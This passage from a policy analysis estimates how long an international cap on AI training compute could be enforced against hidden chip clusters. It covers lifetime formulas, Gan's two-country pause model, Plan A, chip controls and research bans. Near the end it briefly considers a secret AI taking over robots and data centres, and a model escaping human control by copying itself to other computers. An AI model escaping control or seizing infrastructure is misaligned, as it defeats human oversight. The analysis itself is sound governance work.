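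These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. An R of 1,000 is a generous assumption. If the ceiling run is 10^26 FLOP, the unwatched actor can perform only 10^23 FLOP in a year, about what eight H100s can do at 40% of their rated speed. The next table uses larger clusters, sets s to 1.3, and takes a from the range of 1.5 to 6 that seems plausible for new abilities under a cap.

| Chips the actor can hide | R | Lifetime at a = 1.5 | Lifetime at a = 3 | Lifetime at a = 6 |
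|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 500 | 9.3 years | 4.6 years | 3.0 years |
| 160 H100s | 50 | 5.9 years | 2.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 3,000 H100s | 2.7 | 1.5 years | 0.7 years | 0.5 years |

The first row is the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. The last row describes a fairly modest state project. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that smugglers had brought more than 300,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and 3,000 is 1% of that. If a government hid even that many, the cap would protect against it for less than two years in every column.

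How long a cap can be enforced depends on the actor. It could fail against a state well supplied with chips long before it failed against a university or a criminal group. For it to last against states too, governments would have to find most of the hidden chips before the cap began or soon after.

The growth factor s depends on the rules for new chips. If smugglers can replace old chips with new ones, a hidden cluster of the same size can do more work each year, and a reasonable guess for s is 1.3. If all new chips go to monitored data centres, s could fall to about 1, or lower as hidden chips break down. If a = 3, lowering s from 1.3 to 1 extends the cap's lifetime against 160 H100s from 2.9 years to 3.6. The gain is modest because most of the shrinkage comes from algorithms.

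The lifetime depends on the logarithm of R, so even a large error in R has a limited effect when progress is fast. If the ceiling run needs ten times as much compute as expected, the lifetime grows by 1.7 years at a = 3 and s = 1.3. The same error adds almost 13 years at a = 1.2 with no growth in unwatched compute. A forecast of a very long lifetime is therefore very sensitive to a guess about the level at which danger begins.

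The formula assumes steady progress, but a single discovery that cut the ceiling run by a factor of 100 would remove 3.4 years from the lifetime at a = 3. It also leaves out failed experiments, which would delay a violator, and the option of further training an existing model, which could save a violator much of the work. The formula gives the date when a year-long run first becomes possible, but a violator would still have to finish the run, and perhaps nobody will try.

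The formula also doesn't include the time governments have to respond after a breach. In an agreement between two large powers, that time could run out even if the location of every chip is known.

### Gan's model of a pause between two countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research. Their chip stocks keep growing, and compute doubles every six months. The danger is that one country secretly resumes development.

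The follower in the model has two sources of progress:

monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

The second term represents ideas spreading from the leader, which close a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month. Gan sets δ at 10.6%. At the start, this accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. As the follower approaches a leader who has stopped, there is less left to copy, and more of its progress has to come from its own slower research. It therefore takes 12 months to close a six-month gap.

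Growing compute shortens that time. Suppose the follower waits until the second year of the pause before it cheats. Neither the leader nor the follower has advanced by then, but the follower has more chips for its research. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. After two years, the leader's visible advantage is unchanged, but the leader has less than half as long to discover the cheating and restart its programme.

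Gan then asks when both countries would prefer to keep the agreement. Each country's outcomes have a value:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries keep to the pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

If monitoring discovers cheating at an average rate of m findings a month, and the rival has w months to respond, the chance that it discovers nothing in time is e^(−mw). A cheat who is caught ends up in a race. Keeping the agreement is therefore at least as good as cheating when

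1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5

which means that m must be at least 0.383 / w. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring the countries need.

Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m points. Neither country will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 points it gains from avoiding a race, so m can't exceed 1.5 / 27, or 0.056. Both conditions can hold only while w is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that level 18.9 months into the pause, and from then on the countries would no longer both choose to do enough monitoring.

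Other assumptions give very different dates:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can work |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

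Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer, which makes keeping to it more valuable and cheating less tempting. With cheaper monitoring, the 31.8-month result reflects the end of the planned three-year pause. After that, the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up.

These dates are not estimates of how long a real agreement would last. Gan assumes the values of the outcomes, the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project. In the main example, Gan also assumes that the time available to respond to cheating by the leader stays fixed at 12 months. If that time shrinks too, the agreement can fail after 12.4 months.

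The assumed level of danger matters just as much. The AI Futures Project's scenario puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development proceeds at full speed. With risks derived from that figure, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than restart, so its threat to respond is not credible. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the agreement is worth less because racing is less dangerous, and it stops working almost immediately.

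Gan also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the model, a follower that cheats can overtake the paused leader, but once the leader restarts, it still reaches the final level of ability first. If only the final level mattered, cheating would not be decisive.

A more serious problem for a safety agreement is that, in the model, a 32% chance of discovering a secret programme in time is enough to deter cheating. This is because a country compares the average result of cheating with the value of the pause. At that level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Anyone who thinks that one breach could be catastrophic would want much better odds. Cutting the chance of success to 5% would require m to be 3.0 / w, which is 0.25 even at the start of the pause. At Gan's baseline cost, that is about four and a half times as much monitoring as either country would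 pay for.

In the model, any pause that lets compute grow still has a weakness. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a similar objection to Plan A, which would hold back software from about 2030 while total compute grew roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal broke down, AI development could accelerate much faster than it would have without the pause.

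Gan's clock would slow down under a cap that also limited the supply of chips, and it would stop if research capacity stopped growing. But better algorithms would start it again, because they would let a cheating country catch up without more chips.

### What governments can't undo

Governments can renegotiate an agreement if monitoring turns out to be too weak, but some losses of control are permanent. Barnett ranks the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how hard they are to reverse. Flawed chip monitoring and a state's refusal to admit inspectors are reversible. Tracking down chips that have already spread is difficult. The creation of a dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse, and so is algorithmic progress, because people can't unlearn a published method.

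A cap therefore starts to lose its effectiveness before governments adopt it. Suppose algorithms improve by a factor of 6 a year without a cap and by a factor of 3 with one, while unwatched compute grows by a factor of 1.3 a year in both cases. Each year of delay in adopting the cap would then shorten the time it can be enforced by about a year and a half. If the cap didn't slow algorithmic progress, each year of delay would shorten that time by exactly one year, and enforcement would fail on the same date no matter when the cap began.

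Governments would have no clear warning that time was running out. Barnett points out that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model could start a dangerous round of automated research. Governments might recognize either threshold only after it had been crossed. Barnett therefore recommends acting early, while the measures still cost relatively little.

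That is a reasonable argument for preparations such as tracking chips, which governments could relax later. It is a weaker argument for an immediate cap, because the point of no return could be close or decades away, and a strict cap has large drawbacks in either case.

Barnett also argues that restraining AI progress for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research. This is clearly right if the aim is to keep models from improving at all, since the best legal model gets better as soon as someone finds a better method. If the aim is only to keep everyone below the capability ceiling, a cap with a large margin should last longer. A cap would fail against violators within a few months only if R were small or algorithms improved very quickly. For example, with R at 4, a at 3 and s at 1.3, the lifetime is one year, and raising a to 60 shortens it to about four months.

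Both conditions could apply at once if governments waited until models were close to the ceiling. A cap on training compute would then give them little time to do anything else, and Barnett's warning would be about right.

### Informal estimates of the time gained

Estimates in online discussions of these plans range from a few years to several decades. One forum commenter calculated that capping training runs at their current maximum size would gain about seven years if dangerous AI were otherwise five years away. Another participant did not expect a slowdown to stay stable for more than five to ten years.

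The seven-year figure comes from comparing two trends. The size of the largest runs grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, and better algorithms add a factor of 3. If the growth in compute stops, algorithms have to supply all of the remaining progress. Calling the yearly growth in compute c, the time gained is

extra years = years until danger without a freeze × ln c / ln a

With five years until danger and c at 4.5, this gives 6.8 years for a = 3. The result changes a lot with faster or slower algorithms:

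| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Extra years gained by the freeze |
|---|---|
| 1.5× | 18.5 |
| 3× | 6.8 |
| 6× | 4.2 |
| 10× | 3.3 |
| 20× | 2.5 |
| 60× | 1.8 |

The table assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate before and after the freeze. If the freeze slowed improvement from a factor of 6 to a factor of 3, it would gain about 10 years. Slowing it from 3 to 1.5 would gain about 27. Whether research depends on large runs therefore matters more here than the size of the runs being frozen.

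A cap below today's largest runs would gain more time. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, models trained under the cap would take 5.7 years to reach the level of Grok 4. But this calculation covers only developers who obey the law, and a secret run could end the benefit much sooner.

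The estimate of 15 to 30 years comes from the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The commenter appears to work for Lightcone, an organisation whose staff spent many months on the scenario. The proposal is to heavily restrict the supply of compute and accept that algorithms will keep improving, though much more slowly because researchers would have fewer chips. The commenter thinks this alone would gain that much time "in many" possible worlds, but gives no calculation.

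The estimate requires algorithmic progress to slow under a cap. Suppose again that dangerous AI is five years away, with compute growing by a factor of 4.5 a year and algorithms improving by a factor of 3. With compute held fixed, algorithmic progress would have to slow to a factor of 1.9 a year to add 15 years, and to about 1.45 to add 30. These rates are similar to those researchers have found in small runs of a fixed size, so the estimate isn't absurd. But they are near the bottom of the plausible range under a cap, and AI systems that do research could push the rate up.

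Some participants in the discussion doubted that limits on data centres could work for long. One argued that researchers who could still publish freely would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another participant thought a small laboratory was unlikely to find such an algorithm, since most past progress has depended on scale.

The AI Futures Project aims for a shorter delay. In its scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Alexander, the project calculates that a state hiding 1.5% of its computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is much longer than the lifetimes in the earlier table, partly because the declared projects in Plan A keep advancing.

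The agreement might fail politically before it reaches any of these technical limits. Alexander regards its collapse as the greatest risk of moving too slowly. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, but New START was suspended in 2023 under the strain of Russia's war in Ukraine and expired in 2026. By Alexander's count, the nuclear agreement with Iran held for barely two years.

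How long a cap can be enforced also affects the choice between slowing AI development and stopping it completely. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi reports that the people who wrote the scenario are sympathetic to a complete shutdown but don't recommend it, because they expect that an agreement to shut down would be unstable and hard to win support for. If an agreement is likely to collapse, slowing development at least produces some safety research first. Stopping would look more attractive if the agreement could last for decades.

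One of the scenario's authors has guessed that an international slowdown would have a 35% to 40% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously less effective within five years. If the risk stayed constant, the agreement would have about a 24% chance of lasting 15 years intact and a 6% chance of lasting 30. So even if tight limits on chips could hold AI back for that long, the agreement would probably fail first.

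## Measures that could make a cap last longer, and their costs

Governments could enforce a cap for longer by keeping chips out of hidden clusters or by slowing research into better algorithms, and they would gain much more time by doing both. Lowering the cap each year keeps dangerous training illegal but doesn't make violators easier to find. Building defences doesn't extend enforcement either, though it could reduce the harm from a breach. Governments could enforce any of these limits through licences, a single international AI project or threats of force.

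### Lowering the cap as algorithms improve

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an essay in TIME magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide limit on training compute, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, that would fall over the years to compensate for more efficient algorithms. Under another proposal, *Keep the Future Human*, an international agency would agree limits with member states and adjust them as algorithms improved.

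Lowering the cap does not change the enforcement lifetime, but each reduction brings more ordinary computing under the ban. In the next table, the cap starts at the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose and falls by a factor of 3 every year. The table assumes that an H100 runs at 40% of its rated speed.

| Years from the start | Cap | Time for one H100 to reach it | Comparable work |
|---|---|---|---|
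| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 80 years | A quarter of DeepSeek-R1's training |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 9 years | A model of about one billion parameters |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 1 year | A run that Scher and colleagues would only monitor |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 40 days | GPT-2, from 2019 |
| 9 | 5 × 10^19 FLOP | 36 hours | The experiments behind the first transformer |

After six years, someone with one H100 could exceed the legal cap in under six weeks. After nine, someone with a graphics card a tenth as fast could exceed it in about two weeks, so enforcing the cap would require monitoring home computers.

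A low cap would also restrict harmless scientific models. Barnett would allow some training in narrow, safe fields. Yudkowsky considered one exception, for biology models that never train on internet text, but would drop it if it complicated the ban at all. Exceptions would make a low cap easier for scientists to accept, but inspectors would have to check what each model was for as well as how much compute it used.

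Governments would also need to know how fast to lower the cap. If they divided it by 3 each year while algorithms improved by a factor of 6 each year, a hundredfold margin would disappear after 6.6 years, compared with 2.6 years under a fixed cap. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, so regulators might be slow to notice the faster progress. Barnett recommends that governments require developers to report their models' abilities and their stocks of hardware, and protect employees who report violations, which would help governments set the cap as well as enforce it.

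Much of the criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum of Yudkowsky's essay was about its call for governments to be willing to bomb an illegal data centre. One commenter wrote that accepting a higher risk of nuclear war makes sense for someone who is 99% sure of doom, but is "absolutely insane" for someone who puts the chance below 20%. A milder version of this argument applies to lowering the cap. Each reduction forbids more harmless work, so people need to be more worried about AI to think it worthwhile.

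### Limiting the supply of chips

Controls on chips limit how much computing power violators can hide and how fast it grows. Barnett proposes several that governments could adopt now without restricting AI development itself. Governments would look for stockpiles of AI chips at home and abroad, and enforce export controls more strictly. New chips would have a tamper-resistant device that reports their location, and would stop working without proof of where they were. The device would have to stay on at all times, because inspectors could learn nothing from one that the owner can disable.

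Barnett would also limit direct sales to small buyers and have them use chips remotely through cloud companies, which would keep the chips in a few large data centres that inspectors can find. Users would then depend on cloud companies, most of them American. This conflicts with Woodward and Rogoyski's advice that smaller states should run AI on computers under their own control, so those states would probably object.

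New chips are much easier to track than chips already sold, because they come from so few factories. Barnett wants governments to preserve this advantage by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment, at least to countries unlikely to accept inspections later. A new way of making chips without huge factories would undermine the policy, but new manufacturing processes have usually taken decades to mature. A more immediate problem is that countries cut off from the equipment have a reason to develop their own.

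None of this recovers the chips that governments have already lost track of, such as those smuggled into China.

Hidden chips wear out, however. One participant in the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* believes that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. Suppose a violator has 160 hidden H100s, a fifth of them fail each year, and strict controls prevent it from replacing them. If the ceiling run needs 10^26 FLOP today and algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, the cap could be enforced for 4.5 years. If the violator could keep upgrading its chips at the usual rate, the cap could be enforced for only 2.9 years. The five-year lifespan is only an informal guess, and chips kept in storage might last longer.

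### Destroying chips and factories

The same participant proposed that the United States, its allies and China go much further and destroy a large part of existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the most advanced chipmaking machines. They would also break up the teams that know how to build these machines. If the agreement later collapsed, countries would need an estimated 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again, which would leave time to negotiate a new agreement.

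With far fewer chips, researchers could also run fewer experiments. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about 6 times slower (80% range: 3.5 to 8). If ordinary algorithmic progress slowed as much, progress that multiplies efficiency by 3 each year would instead multiply it by about 1.2. The slowdown would probably be smaller while people still do much of the research, because human researchers depend less on chips than AI researchers do.

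Destroying the industry would be extremely expensive. The proponent of this measure expects a huge stock market crash and large compensation payments to the companies. It would also delay the benefits of advanced AI, and another participant argued that postponing rapid economic growth for a century is much worse than postponing it for a decade. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that a long delay also leaves the world exposed to dangers AI might help with, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Because these other risks add up as the risk from AI falls, he concludes that the best delay is probably decades rather than centuries.

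The AI Futures Project also lists a more moderate option, in which countries limit their stocks or purchases of AI chips much as arms treaties limit weapons. This would avoid destroying working factories, but it would give up most of the delay gained from the 10 to 20 years needed to rebuild them. It would also require a reliable count of each country's chips, which smuggling makes difficult.

### Restricting research

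Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances towards superintelligence. They would also ban research that makes their agreement harder to verify, such as work on training one model across many separate clusters. Barnett wants such bans to cover general abilities as narrowly as possible, so that people can still develop safe, specialised AI. General and specialised research are hard to separate, because a better way of training a language model may also help a biologist train a protein model.

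Research restrictions slow algorithmic progress, and they work much better when combined with limits on chips. In the next table, the hypothetical violator again has 160 hidden H100s, and the ceiling run is 10^26 FLOP.

| Measures | Enforcement lifetime |
|---|---|
| None: algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and the violator keeps upgrading its chips | 2.9 years |
| A fifth of the hidden chips fail each year and the violator can't replace them | 4.5 years |
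| Algorithms improve half as fast (a factor of 1.7 a year) | 4.8 years |
| Both | 12 years |

Together, the two measures add about nine years, while either one alone adds less than two. Better algorithms reduce the compute a violator needs each year, but the violator also loses chips. When algorithms improve slowly, the loss of chips cancels about 40% of that improvement.

Enforcing a research ban would be harder than tracking chips. Many important methods took so little compute to develop that monitoring data centres would not reveal the research. Barnett suggests keeping track of the few researchers who can advance the frontier and interviewing them regularly. But these researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a government that keeps its military research secret would have trouble proving that it has no banned programme.

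In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter pointed to American laws that restrict what experts may publish about military radar and nuclear weapons. The commenter proposed allowing only researchers with security clearances to handle advanced AI knowledge and making it a serious crime to spread that knowledge. The proposal would also have American and Chinese officials work inside each other's laboratories.

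One of the scenario's authors was open to stricter limits if there were enough political support, but objected that they would restrict free speech and make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Another participant asked what would happen if the officials learned of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Both governments would then know the method and could each use it in secret. So keeping a discovery from the public would help against criminals and small groups, but much less against the states that oversee the research.

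The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it looks, because building a nuclear weapon takes scarce material as well as knowledge, while someone who learns a new algorithm may be able to test it on a few ordinary chips.

Interviews would catch even less if AI systems did most of the research. Governments would then have to monitor how people use existing models, for instance by checking data centres' workloads for AI research or by restricting chips to approved models. If rival states didn't trust that monitoring, they might have to switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. People would then lose the use of existing models, which Scher and colleagues want to preserve. Since AI systems already do part of the research, a ban would face this problem from the start.

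### Plan A and public research

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments let declared projects use more compute every year but try to slow algorithmic progress, because new algorithms tend to spread to secret projects and chips don't. A secret project that starts with 1% of the world's AI computing power would see its share fall to 0.01% if declared compute grew 100-fold. Regulators also steer researchers towards methods that are hard to copy or useless to a small project, such as huge collections of training tasks or algorithms that work only in large runs.

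The plan would also make AI research public. As Planned Obsolescence explains, anyone could see the code, designs and experimental results that a company's own researchers see, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay protected. If governments disliked something a company was doing, they could discuss it and agree to ban it.

A blogger who works at METR argues that making AI companies' research public would make AI much easier to regulate. METR currently has to explain in advance why each piece of information it wants to publish is relevant to a specific risk, and companies can redact their answers. If the research were public, outside scientists and competitors could check whether a company was following the rules. But companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The blogger expects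 governments to accept, at most, a more limited system of outside audits.

Publishing everything is also supposed to slow research, because companies gain less from a discovery they have to share. This effect is probably weak, since companies could still profit from being first, and Google published the transformer without a law requiring it. In a podcast that a commenter quotes, Romeo Dean, who worked on the plan, agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

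It is doubtful that regulators could achieve this. One critic in the forum discussion imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about new training data, with a model that seems slightly cleverer but barely improves on standard tests. Companies in Europe and the United States copy the method while an American agency with 200 staff is still talking to its Indian counterpart. The critic thinks this kind of regulation would slow progress by a factor of two at most and would favour companies that bend the rules. In the earlier table, a slowdown of that size adds about two years.

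Another critic objects that the AI Futures Project's plan describes in detail how countries would monitor compute but has no procedure for deciding what to allow. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but that even countries deciding case by case would be an improvement on the present. That may be true, but slow negotiations would let a new method spread before anyone could ban it.

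Public research also helps small actors directly. They would get every published method without paying for the experiments, and might use some to improve models they have already downloaded. In the discussion of thezvi's post on the plan, someone replied that sudden breakthroughs that work with far less compute than the leaders use have been rare. Even so, ordinary improvements would add up.

### The danger of idle chips

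Davidson's main objection to Plan A is that its growing stock of chips would make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. Forethought's article cites an estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about 5 times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, after compute had grown 100-fold, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks. By 2040, it could take less than a day. A country that broke the agreement could also immediately use all the published methods that regulators had banned.

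The most extreme figures are probably too high because, as a commenter on Forethought's article points out, some experiments take time however many chips a laboratory has. But even a much smaller acceleration would leave governments little time to respond. Plan A relies on the threat that rivals would destroy a violator's data centres, and Davidson doubts that they would carry it out, given the high cost to their own economies.

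Davidson also worries that the plan strengthens China. America's share of the world's AI computing power would fall from 80% to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%, and China would have access to all the published research. If the deal then failed, the United States would be in a weaker position than before.

According to thezvi, the most common objection to Plan A is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, in which case there would be no reason to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefers a complete shutdown, but thinks that attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades governments to adopt one.

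### Limiting compute and letting algorithms advance

Davidson leans towards the opposite plan, in which governments stop building data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. That would leave far fewer idle chips to use if the agreement collapsed. Governments could also change course more easily, since adding chips later is much simpler than persuading owners to destroy them. The AI Futures Project accepts that limits on compute would be easier to enforce than its own plan.

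The main safety risk is that better algorithms may produce models that are harder to supervise. Large models can reason in text that people can read, but more efficient ones may reason in internal signals that nobody understands. New algorithms can also leak, so Davidson suggests stronger security and methods that work only in very large runs or on the specialised hardware of declared projects.

One of the scenario's authors replied that a secret project would matter more if everyone else had few chips. For example, if a secret project had 1% of all chips and governments destroyed 90% of the others, its share would rise to about 9%. In Plan A, a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would give a country little military advantage, because declared projects would have far more. If governments had dismantled the chip industry, the same cluster might be among the largest in the world, and the secret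 project could keep improving its algorithms while countries argued about how to restart AI development.

The participant who proposed dismantling the industry was less worried about secret projects, because countries willing to destroy their own chip factories would probably be too afraid of AI to start one. The participant put the chance that spies would discover such a project at over 70%. A secret AI would also have fewer robots and data centres to take over, though that helps only against a military takeover.

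Limiting chips is the better approach for a cap with a fixed ceiling. Declared projects have to stop below the ceiling, so extra chips would not keep them ahead of a violator. Publishing all research would make a training run at the ceiling cheaper. Sharing research only with inspectors would avoid some of that drop in cost, and the AI Futures Project mentions filtered transparency as a variant worth studying.

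### Building defences before abilities spread

All of these measures only delay when more actors can build dangerous models. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz want governments to use the delay to prepare. They use the term "critical period" for the time between a leading developer's discovery of a capability and its spread to actors with fewer resources. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls such a period an "adaptation buffer". During this time, leading developers would give governments the warnings and defensive tools that Pilz and colleagues suggest.

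Without a cap, this period may be short. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.3 a year and the compute needed to match an existing ability falls by a factor of 10 a year, someone with a tenth of the leader's budget can reproduce that ability after about 11 months, and someone with a hundredth after about 22 months. That may be enough time to repair widely used software, but probably not to replace old equipment in every hospital and power station.

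Under a cap, leading developers could not give such warnings, so governments would have to use existing models and whatever time the cap provides to prepare for abilities that no model has shown. They might spend money on defences against the wrong threats. The AI Futures Project imagines a defence budget of $100 trillion in the mid-2030s, paid for by extraordinary economic growth, and lists how best to spend it as an open question.

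Defences don't depend on a rival keeping an agreement. A country that fixes flaws in its software is safer whether or not the cap holds, and it is better protected from ordinary criminals too, so fewer people are likely to object to defences than to limits on research or chips.

The main weakness of defensive measures is that attacking is sometimes much easier than defending. Heim and Pilz give the example of biotechnology, where even a defender with a better model may be unable to prevent harm. Some specialised biology models also take little compute to train, so a cap might not cover them. Heim and Pilz recommend that governments act early to delay the spread of abilities that favour attackers, including by restricting access to compute.

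Defences may also fail against a model that escapes human control and copies itself to other computers. Barnett cites a report by the research organisation RAND on extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions. Even these might not work, because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.
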